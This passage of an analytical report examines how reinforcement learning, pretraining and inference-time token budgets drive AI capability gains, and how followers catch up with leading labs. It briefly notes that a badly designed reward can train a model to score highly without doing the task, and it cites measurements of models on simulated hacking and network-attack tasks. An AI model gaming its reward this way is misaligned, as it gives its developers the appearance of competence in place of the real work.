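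| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Losses can only be compared within a company. At OpenAI, GPT-4.5's much larger pretraining run raised the score by 10 points over GPT-4o. o1 gained 15.5 points with no change in loss, and o3 gained another 6.5. At Anthropic, most of the gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model with a reasoning mode.

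Equal loss rules out better text prediction as the explanation for the later models' higher scores, but several other explanations remain. o1 and o3 write far more before answering than GPT-4o does, so their scores include the effect of extra inference-time compute. OpenAI also trained o3 to use tools. And developers fine-tune models on examples between pretraining and RL, which can improve them without changing the published loss.

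o1 and o3 may not share a base model either. A commenter in *Fine-tune base model on synthetic long CoT problem solving examples* suspected that OpenAI built o3 on a version of GPT-4o that it had further trained on o1's outputs. If so, part of o3's gain came from o1's RL rather than its own. The comparison also gives the size of the gain but not the amount of compute used to produce it, so it can't be used to calculate the return on that compute.

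Kaplan uses these figures to argue against basing safety limits on pretraining loss, since such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Pachocki, who proposed such limits, holds that other methods mostly harness intelligence that pretraining creates. Both can be right, because RL can add 22 points to a model's score and still depend on what the model learned in pretraining. If so, a follower with a weaker base model would gain less from the same RL.

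### What does a gain from RL cost?

Ord thinks RL is a very inefficient way to improve a model. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares how much information a model can get per token in pretraining and in RL. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from one token of pretraining. Allowing for how common each token is lowers this to about 11 bits. In RL, the model must write a whole attempt before it is marked right or wrong, and that mark carries at most one bit. If the attempt is 12,288 tokens long, pretraining offers up to 135,000 times as much information per token.

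That ratio is too high for a model that already predicts well. At a loss of 0.9, the next token carries only about 1.3 bits of information on average, which reduces the ratio to about 16,000. The bits also aren't equally useful. Many pretraining bits record which of two synonyms a writer picked, whereas the RL bit records whether the model solved the problem.

If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to teach the same thing, it would still scale just as well. On a logarithmic compute axis, its curve would be shifted right by four orders of magnitude but rise just as steeply. Its returns would diminish faster only if each bit of information took more compute to learn as training went on. That could well happen, since a task that takes ten times as many tokens to attempt uses ten times as much compute for the same one-bit pass-or-fail grade.

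In October 2025 Ord estimated the slope more directly, from two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. The charts showed scores on the AIME mathematics contest against the logarithm of compute, one for RL training and one for inference. The RL line rose about half as steeply as the inference line, so raising the score from 20% to 80% would take about 100 times as much inference compute or about 10,000 times as much RL compute. He estimated that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would take roughly a million times as much RL compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, no developer can afford a further increase of that size.

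Ord also compared reasoning models with their predecessors at different answer lengths. He concluded that most of the improvement came from letting the models write more, and that the gain at a fixed length was fairly small. If so, the developer or its customers have to pay for most of the improvement every time a model answers a question.

Public comparisons can't establish how much of the gain comes from RL and how much from longer reasoning. The models also differ in their base model, other training and test settings, so the gain left over after accounting for length isn't a clean measure of RL. A model that hasn't learned to reason at length also benefits much less from being allowed to, so there's no unique way to divide the gain between RL and length. OpenAI (2025) reported that o3 outperformed o1 in ChatGPT at equal latency and cost, which suggests that not all of the gain came from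 spending more per answer. But that is a developer's claim about its own product, and cheaper hardware or software could have contributed.

The need for longer answers may also be temporary. A developer can let a model reason at length, keep the attempts that pass a check and train the next model on them, which may let it reach the same answers with less reasoning. Part of today's apparent gain from inference would then become a gain from training in the next generation, so comparing two models at one moment could overstate how much the improvement depends on long answers.

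### Controlled experiments

Khatri and colleagues avoided many of these problems by training the same models under controlled conditions. They used over 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on 1,000 mathematics problems that they had held back from training. The share of attempts that succeeded followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

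R is the success rate after RL compute C, R0 is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one set of runs, B was about 2 for the team's preferred recipe, ScaleRL. With that value the formula gives:

| RL compute | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Half of Cmid | 20% |
| Cmid | 50% |
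| 2 × Cmid | 80% |
| 4 × Cmid | 94% |
| 8 × Cmid | 98% |

The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. They also found that a method that looked better in a short run could have a lower ceiling, so ranking methods by their early scores can be misleading.

Calculating the final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe. Larger batches and a different formula for updating the model also raised it. Allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but led to a better final result. Other details, such as how to average over attempts, mostly affected how fast the model reached its ceiling. When the team removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, the ceiling barely changed, so some of these fixes substitute for one another.

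The larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, needed only a sixth of the RL compute to overtake the 8-billion-parameter model, and its ceiling was much higher. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, ranks model size as the most important of the four ways to scale RL in this study. The Scout result is the most favourable in the controlled work for leaders with larger base models, but it compares only two models, which differ in more than size.

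These results seem to contradict Ord's. In the table, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes four times the compute, but Ord's reading of the o1 chart implied 10,000 times. The two measure different things. Khatri's model was trained repeatedly on one set of problems, then tested on problems of the same kind. OpenAI was presumably training o1 on a much broader mix, and the AIME measured only part of the benefit. Training a narrow skill to its limit may take little compute, while general improvement takes a lot because it requires many such skills.

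The ceiling also partly reflects the experiment's design. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so any curve fitted to one has to flatten. More compute in this experiment meant more passes over the same problems, but a developer can add harder problems and start a new curve. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments (sets of practice tasks), which suggests that the supply of good tasks matters as much as compute. The tasks also need well-designed rewards, because a bad one can train the model to get a high score without doing the task.

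A successor, *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), studied how to divide a fixed RL budget, using about 120,000 GPU-hours on three base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The team varied the number of problems in each batch, the number of attempts at each problem and the number of updates, whose product is the total number of attempts. As the budget grew, the best results came from making more attempts at each problem, not only from training for longer. The best number of attempts per problem eventually levelled off. In one series on easier problems it was 512, even though the team tried as many as 2,048.

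Cheng and colleagues also found evidence that RL can do more than make existing skills more reliable, at least in small models. On problems the base model already solved 30% to 60% of the time, RL mainly improved reliability. On problems it solved at most about 6% of the time, many attempts produced a few successes, and training on these let the model solve problems it had almost never solved before. RL still needs the base model to succeed occasionally. The team expects gains to saturate for any fixed base model and set of problems.

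Neither study trained a model close to the frontier, so the exact numbers won't carry over. Both suggest that when RL stalls, more compute on the same model and tasks won't help much, and the developer needs better tasks or a better base model.

### Did progress speed up?

If RL had produced only a one-time improvement, capability should have jumped and then kept improving at its old pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time), an index of mathematics tests and an index built from WeirdML. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the scores of models released up to a certain date and checked which best predicted scores over the following six months. They then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

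A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, was the best predictor on every index except WeirdML. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test is better evidence of a speed-up than of its exact shape.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't focused on in RL. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the result fits a narrower reading of the other measures, that progress sped up mainly where RL should help most. Those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

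The test can't show that RL alone caused the speed-up, because developers began using more RL, more inference-time compute and visible reasoning within the same few months. The timing doesn't quite fit either, since Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizon to October. With so few record-setting models, though, a fitted date can easily be several months off.

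Both measures could also share a flaw. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum comment, objects that researchers design benchmarks in response to existing models, and that the size of a point on the ECI depends on the index's assumptions. Two such measures may then both show faster progress without confirming each other. The objection is fair for small differences in slope, but it poorly explains o3's lead over GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released less than a year earlier.

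### One speed-up per company

If OpenAI's rate of improvement doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, as nostalgebraist observed, the frontier's rate has not doubled twice. OpenAI's speed-up let it overtake its rivals, and for a while its models were the frontier. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either change, so its own speed-up let it catch up. In nostalgebraist's interpretation, large-scale RL caused both changes and reached Anthropic more than a year after OpenAI.

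The equal-loss models fit the first half of this account. OpenAI gained 22 AECI points from GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025, or 24 a year. Anthropic gained about 15 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, over eight months of the same period. AI help with research probably didn't cause OpenAI's gain, because coding agents were still weak in 2024.

The case for Anthropic is weaker. It already had a reasoning model in February 2025, so a change late that year could only reflect a decision to use much more RL, not the start of it. The date of the change is also in doubt, because Anthropic fitted a single line of 13.6 AECI points a year to its models up to and including Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Its next Opus model scored within about a point of that line, while Claude Mythos Preview, from a larger family of models, scored almost six points above it.

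A bigger pretrained model would explain the jump with Mythos Preview without any change in RL. Mythos Preview's loss was 0.250, compared with 0.279 for the Sonnet models of 2024 and early 2025. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's progress and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. dprkay attributed the steeper slope to Anthropic's use of its own models in research, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to the same cause. METR also acknowledged that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

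OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 is therefore good evidence of what RL and longer answers can do together. Anthropic's later speed-up probably had several causes, and nobody outside the company can separate them yet.

### Will the speed-up last, and who gets it?

Part of the boost from RL had to be temporary. A developer whose RL takes 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining can raise RL compute about 27-fold, on top of any growth in pretraining, before the two are equal. After that, RL compute can grow only about as fast as the company's total compute, unless the company shifts compute away from pretraining. Ord's slope for o1 is 15 AIME points for each tenfold increase in RL compute, so the 27-fold rise would add a one-time gain of about 21 points.

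Progress didn't slow after RL caught up with pretraining, which may have happened at xAI by mid-2025. The ECI record rose at about 17 points a year between November 2025 and mid-2026. If the boost from RL were purely temporary, progress should have slowed. This evidence isn't decisive, because pretraining loss started falling faster in 2026, which could have hidden a slowdown in the gains from RL.

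The lead depends on how quickly followers adopt the method. Take the two ECI trends, 6 points a year without reasoning and 14 with it, and suppose that the follower switches to the faster one some months after the leader. While it waits, the gap widens by 8 points a year. Once both are on the faster trend, the lead in months is:

new lead = (6 × old lead + 8 × delay) / 14

The new lead is a weighted average of the old lead and the follower's delay in adopting RL, so RL lengthens the lead only if that delay is longer than the old lead. With an old lead of six months, a follower that adopts RL four months late ends up 4.9 months behind, even though the gap has grown from 3 points to 5.7. A follower that adopts it a year late ends up 9.4 months behind.

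DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic took more than a year to follow and still caught up with OpenAI. Both cases suggest that followers can get the basic advantage of RL, and that a head start in RL alone doesn't secure a lead.

The formula assumes that the follower eventually improves as fast as the leader, which may be too generous. A company with a smaller base model and fewer good practice tasks would level off at a lower score. If it gained 12 points a year and the leader gained 14, the gap would grow by 2 points a year. After three years the gap would be 6 points wider, which is six months of progress at the follower's pace.

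## Measuring what longer reasoning at the time of use adds

A trained model's capabilities depend on how many tokens it may use on a task. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI estimates the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The best models could handle tasks of roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and roughly 14 hours with 50 million.

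Anyone can buy tokens, so a follower might make up for a weaker model by running it for longer. But a stronger model may get more out of each extra token, in which case larger budgets would add to the leader's advantage. There is evidence for each effect, on different kinds of tasks.

### How extra compute helps

The most direct way to use more inference-time compute is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. It can split a problem into steps, check each one and go back when it finds a mistake. An agent, meaning a model that uses tools such as a command line, does this over many turns, for example by running a program, reading the error message and trying a different fix. Researchers call this serial scaling because each step builds on the earlier ones.

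Long runs eventually fill the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In context compaction, the model summarises the older part of its work, and the software replaces that part with the summary so that the run can continue. The summary may leave out something the model needs later.

With repeated attempts, a model starts the task from scratch each time, and a selector picks one of the results. The selector can be a set of software tests, a vote or another model. Starting again helps when an early mistake would spoil the rest of an attempt, because the next attempt may avoid it.

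Developers can also split a task among several agents and have one of them combine the results. This saves time when the parts are independent, and each agent gets its own context window. It helps less when each step depends on the previous one, and the agents use some of their tokens to coordinate.

### Repeated attempts need a way to recognise the right answer

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

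1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. A model with a 10% chance per attempt needs only 10 attempts to reach 65%. So when success rates are low, making ten times as many attempts can substitute for using a model that is ten times as reliable.

But the formula only gives the chance that at least one of the answers is right. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, 500 attempts produce about five right answers and 495 wrong ones. Choosing one of them at random gives a 1% chance of being right, the same as a single attempt.

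A vote works if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose 40% of attempts give the right answer and 30% make the same mistake. With enough attempts, the vote will almost always be right. If the figures are reversed, adding attempts makes the vote more likely to be wrong, until it almost always is.

Most checkers are imperfect too. Suppose that a checker accepts every right answer but also some wrong ones, and that the developer uses the first answer it accepts. For a model with a 1% chance per attempt:

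| Share of wrong answers the checker accepts | Chance that the accepted answer is right |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |

More attempts make it more likely that the checker accepts an answer, but they don't improve these figures. On hard problems, the checker's error rate therefore has to be well below the model's success rate.

An average success rate can also mislead. A model that scores 1% on a benchmark might have a 1% chance of solving each problem, or it might always solve one problem in a hundred and never solve the rest. In the second case, 500 attempts are no better than one. Researchers have to test the model on each problem repeatedly to tell the two cases apart.

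### Where the curves kept rising

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI measured how scores rose with the token budget for 12 models on seven benchmarks (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). They ran six of the models on five of the benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (programming), FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam or HLE (expert questions from many subjects) and HealthBench (medical questions). For the other two, they reused AISI's earlier results on 71 narrow hacking tasks and on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network.

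The team raised budgets to between 5 and 30 million tokens per run on the five main tests, compacted the context whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens, and let models submit up to 999 answers. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether each submission was right and five without. A run stopped early if the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

These budgets count everything a model reads as well as everything it writes. An agent that rereads 100,000 tokens of history on each of 100 turns uses 10 million tokens, even if it writes very little.

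The gains below are averages over the six models. The budgets rose by very different factors, so the last column gives each gain in points per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Budget in the study | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
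| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on the two software tests improve little beyond the usual token budgets. For TerminalBench, this is mainly because the budget grew by only 37%. Its curve was still steep, and all six models were still improving when they ran out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, the curve had become nearly flat.

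The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only twelve problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is less than one and a half problems. Newer models may also have seen some of the problems in training.

Every model's HealthBench score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On HLE, five of the six models levelled off before 5 million tokens when they got no feedback. On the narrow hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million. The team counted a curve as rising if it gained at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. That is a low bar, but other AISI work also found continued improvement. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on The Last Ones and on an attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, with no plateau.

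AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. There is no such test for a doctor's answer to a patient. The HLE results fit this explanation. The larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points when the software showed the model whether its answer was right, and by 8.3 points when it didn't.

Even the 8.3 is a high estimate, because the team counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right, which in effect assumes a perfect selector. When the team counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Success rates didn't change on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a working fix kept it. A small pilot suggested that another language model could pick the right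 submission often enough to recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

### One long run or ten short ones?

A developer with a fixed number of tokens can use them all in one run or split them among several. McFadyen and colleagues compared one full-length run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on HLE and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where they counted an answer as successful if it scored above the median. It added only 3 percentage points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and 6 on TerminalBench.

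Those small gains also needed very large budgets. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short runs overtook one long run only when they had at least 23 million tokens to share. On HLE, the threshold was about 219,000 tokens. A model can usually retry a question in a few thousand tokens, but an agent that has to read a large codebase before it can change anything makes no progress with a small share of the budget.

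*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* finds that the number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies within a narrow range. If success came from lucky guesses, with the same chance at every token, the slowest tenth of successful runs would take at least 22 times as many tokens as the fastest tenth. The narrow range suggests that each task takes a certain amount of work. A benchmark's smooth curve is then the sum of steep curves for individual tasks, as each larger budget brings another group of tasks within reach.

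Agents need more tokens for longer tasks. For each of 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. Agents used thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute and millions on hour-long tasks, and AISI expects week-long tasks to require billions. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

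People also take longer over bigger tasks, so a rising token bill is not always a sign of diminishing returns. Returns are diminishing when the token bill grows faster than the time a person would need for the task.

### Do newer models gain more from the same budget?

Newer models get more out of large budgets on most of these tests. In the earlier AISI experiments, both old and new models improved with extra tokens, but the new ones could make use of more of them. McFadyen and colleagues separated the improvement into three parts, using every benchmark except The Last Ones:

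- Newer models could solve more of the tasks, on all six benchmarks. A task counted if at least two runs solved it.
- They solved those tasks more consistently on five of the six.
- They needed fewer tokens per solution on four of the six.

The additional FrontierMath and hacking tasks were mostly hard. Hard tasks need the most tokens, so a small token budget hides much of the difference between an old model and a new one.

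AISI found the same effect in its estimate of how fast hacking ability is growing. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, over a slightly longer period, that the length of task models could complete doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. If it grows 60% faster at the larger budget, it doubles about every 2.9 months. The factor by which twenty times as many tokens multiplies task length would then be nearly three times as large for a model released a year later.

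That trend is based on few models and has exceptions. AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

Newer models also gained less than older ones from splitting the budget between ten runs, on all five main benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A model that usually succeeds on its first attempt has little to gain from a second. Repeated attempts therefore tend to narrow the gap between older and newer models, while long runs tend to widen it.

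McFadyen's comparison is also limited as evidence about the lead because all 12 models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. It compares the leaders with their own past models instead of with their followers. A year-old Claude and a new open-weight model with the same benchmark score may use extra tokens quite differently.

### Working beyond the training budget

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) explains how two reasoning models with similar scores could respond differently to a larger inference budget. During reinforcement learning, a model practises on attempts of limited length. Some models stop improving once they use more compute on a task than they used in training, while others keep improving well past that point, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. He thinks early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 could not do this, and that developers began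 to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields.

A few unusually long tasks in training shouldn't count as practice at that length, so Tillman sets the training budget, N, where 99% of the training compute went into tasks that used N or less. He then describes a model's extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the improvement beyond N with the trend below it:

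score at C = f(N) + slope × (f(C) − f(N))

C is the compute used on the task, and f is the curve fitted to the scores below N and extended past it. Suppose a model trained with up to 100,000 tokens per task scores 50% at that length, after gaining 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens. The extended curve gives 60% at a million tokens. If the model scores 55% there, its slope is 0.5. If it stops improving at 2 million tokens, its ceiling is 20. A model that doesn't extrapolate at all has a slope of 0.

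Extrapolation could save a developer a great deal of training compute. In the RL recipe described earlier, one update used 768 attempts and at most 9.4 million tokens. At 10 million tokens per attempt, an update would use up to 7.7 billion. A developer whose models can't extrapolate has to train on batches this large to get a model that works well at that length, whereas one whose models can extrapolate may be able to use much shorter tasks. If the leaders know how to make models extrapolate and followers don't, the followers will need much more training compute to get the same ability.

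Outsiders can't measure the ceiling or the slope of a closed model, because its developer doesn't publish N, the length of the runs the model trained on. Curves that keep rising up to 50 million tokens, like those on AISI's hacking tasks, would show extrapolation if the models had trained on runs of 1 million tokens, but not if they had trained on runs of 50 million. Academic teams that train their own models know N and could measure both.

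Tillman expects higher ceilings in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where a model can check its progress. He expects better context management and teams of agents to raise these ceilings further. Open-weight developers publish methods for both, so the leaders might not keep this advantage for long.

In METR's note of 5 December 2026, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich similarly propose that performance depends on both how good the base model is and how effectively the finished model uses additional output, according to Techkoll. Epoch AI's index and METR's own let models write as much as they need, so both would reflect gains of either kind, while pretraining loss would reflect only gains in the base model.

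This could explain how OpenAI's models improved in 2024 and 2025 while their loss stayed flat, but it explains 2026 less well. The indexes show no break when loss began falling faster, so improvement in the use of output would have had to slow at about the same time. That coincidence is possible but needs its own evidence. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

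A direct test would be to run OpenAI's models on the same benchmarks with a tight limit on output. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should follow the loss curve more closely, including the change in early 2026.

### What the mathematical proofs reveal about compute

Extra attempts should help most in mathematics, because software can check a proof step by step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He produced it with internal Claude models, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026). He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that accepts a proof only if every step follows, and the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it the next day.

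Alpöge has published the Lean code, which runs to millions of lines, but no paper explaining the argument in ordinary language. He first said such a paper would be over 250,000 pages long. According to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), he later admitted that this was a joke and put the real length at 60,000 pages.

Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out. The proof's length is a poor basis for estimating it. At ten tokens a line, writing out each million lines once would take 10 million tokens, a modest amount by the standards of AISI's tests, but the failed attempts could have used thousands of times more. Alpöge also said that he had deliberately made the text long and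 that most of it was probably unnecessary, so the finished proof doesn't show how much work was required.

Grey Enlightenment's title is probably right, but that doesn't prove compute made the difference. A customer on a $200 plan would have had less compute and also a different model, since Alpöge used one that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic could separate the two effects by reporting how far the same model got with a hundredth of the tokens, or how far a public model got with all of them. It would also need to say how much Alpöge's own guidance contributed.

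The same limitation applies to the wider set of results. Binder counts dozens of open problems that AI systems solved within a few months, alone or with mathematicians. These results could be turned into a scaling curve only if the companies published how many tokens their models used on each problem, including the ones they failed to solve.

How far the results on proofs apply to other work depends on how well that work can be checked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Software and hacking largely fit that description, but much of law, medicine and management doesn't. In those fields, a leader or a follower could pay for thousands of attempts without being able to tell which one to use.

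### Can a weaker model catch up by using more tokens?

Plotting a stronger and a weaker model's results on the same tasks against the tokens they used shows how many times more tokens the weaker model needs to reach each level of success. If that multiple stays about the same as the tasks get harder, a follower can keep up by using that many times more tokens. If it rises, the stronger model is gaining more from each token. If the weaker model's curve flattens out below the target, no number of tokens will be enough.

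AISI's figures for hacking allow a rough version. The strongest models went from about 2 hours to about 14 when the budget rose from 2.5 to 50 million tokens. Another recent model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Joining each pair of points with a straight line on logarithmic axes, and extending the weaker model's line, gives:

| Length of task | Tokens for the weaker model | Tokens for the stronger models | Multiple |
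|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50 million | 7 million | 7 |
| 14 hours | 400 million (extrapolated) | 50 million | 8 |

The two multiples are the same, given how much AISI rounded its figures. By this measure, the weaker model could keep up by using seven or eight times as many tokens. But with equal budgets, the gap between the models grew from 80 minutes to 10 hours, so the stronger models' gain looks far larger when measured only in hours. The calculation also assumes that the weaker model keeps improving up to 400 million tokens, which nobody has shown.

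*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) also provides evidence that inference tokens can substitute for training compute. It groups models by training compute and compares the best ten in each group at different numbers of inference tokens. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while those trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million.

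Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but his two figures differ by a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both factors are within the range of 10 to 100 that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated earlier. Compute increases less than tokens do, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller. Under the Chinchilla rule it would have about a third as many parameters, so 14 times the tokens would take only about 4.5 times the compute.

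The comparison is loose, though, because the groups contain models from different companies and dates, and differences in data and methods affect the result as well as training compute. Within each group, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute reached higher scores at every token budget. A follower can use more tokens to make up for less training compute over part of the range, but can't reach the highest scores that way.

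Ruiloba Portilla's cleaner comparison uses two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. gpt-oss-120b had nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b and scored higher on every benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as much from each additional token. Based on active parameters, it uses about 1.4 times as much compute per token, so it gained about 3.6 times as much per unit of compute. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more per token.

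The larger model generally had the steeper curve on harder benchmarks and the smaller model on easier ones, partly because a model that already does well on an easy test has little room to improve. Each model had only three reasoning settings, so the exact ratios mean little, but the pattern matches McFadyen's finding that newer models pull ahead on difficult tasks.

When a model is stuck on one step of a task, more tokens mostly produce more failed attempts at that step. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues compared, stopped making progress before using up its 100 million tokens, apparently because it had reached the limit of its abilities. The open-weight GLM-5.2 also stalled partway through the network in the AISI test described earlier.

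These runs cost little for a company. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, an unofficial summary of AISI's experiments, puts a run of 50 million tokens on the narrow hacking tasks at about $10 on average and $60 at most. One recent model used a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, for work that would take an engineer weeks. A billion tokens would cost about $850 at the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, which was $85 per 100 million tokens.

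Whether a follower's extra tokens are worth buying depends on their price. If an open model needed 14 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6, work that costs $85 with Opus would cost about $640 with GLM-5.2 and $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. This is only an illustration, because the factor of 14 comes from science questions and other models. Prices are also falling quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one index of benchmarks has fallen about 73-fold a year, or 27-fold if he weights the data by reliability and leaves out one extreme case. Work that only a rich company would pay for this year may therefore be affordable for many others next year.

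On tasks that both models can do, a follower can often match the leader by using more tokens, sometimes for less money. The leaders' advantage from inference-time compute is in long, difficult tasks, where the weaker model's gains from extra tokens level off sooner. The size of that advantage over the best followers remains uncertain, because AISI's widest comparison included no open-weight models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, which suggests that followers can learn to use long runs too.

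## Judging what a follower can copy and what it must pay for

DeepSeek, Moonshot and other followers learn much of what the leading companies know without paying to discover it. They read published papers, work out unpublished methods from how products behave, and train their own models on answers from the leaders' models. They can't copy chips, which every company has to buy or rent. The best available estimate is that copying makes up for only part of a tenfold difference in compute.

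| Source of the lead | How a follower gets it | What the follower still pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods, such as mixture of experts | Reads the paper | A training run |
| Unpublished methods that outsiders can infer, such as o1's long reasoning | Guesses the method and tests the guess | Experiments, then a training run |
| Behaviour, such as the way a model fixes a bug | Trains on the leader's outputs | Access to the leader's model, and a good model of its own to train |
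| Chips | Buys or rents them | The full price, where export rules allow the sale |

Copying narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that if both adopt the same method, a tenfold gap in compute is still tenfold. Published methods usually help both. For example, the RL rule described earlier, which scores each attempt against the average for its problem, came from DeepSeek, whose papers OpenAI and Anthropic can read. Researchers who change jobs also carry knowledge in both directions.

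Unpublished methods spread too. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Once one company has shown that something works, others can pursue it with less risk of wasted effort. But a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, both use more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need to find out what works.

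### What DeepSeek copied from o1

The clearest test so far began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. OpenAI said it had used RL to teach the model to reason at length but gave few details, and it showed customers only a summary of the reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 four months later and published its weights and method.

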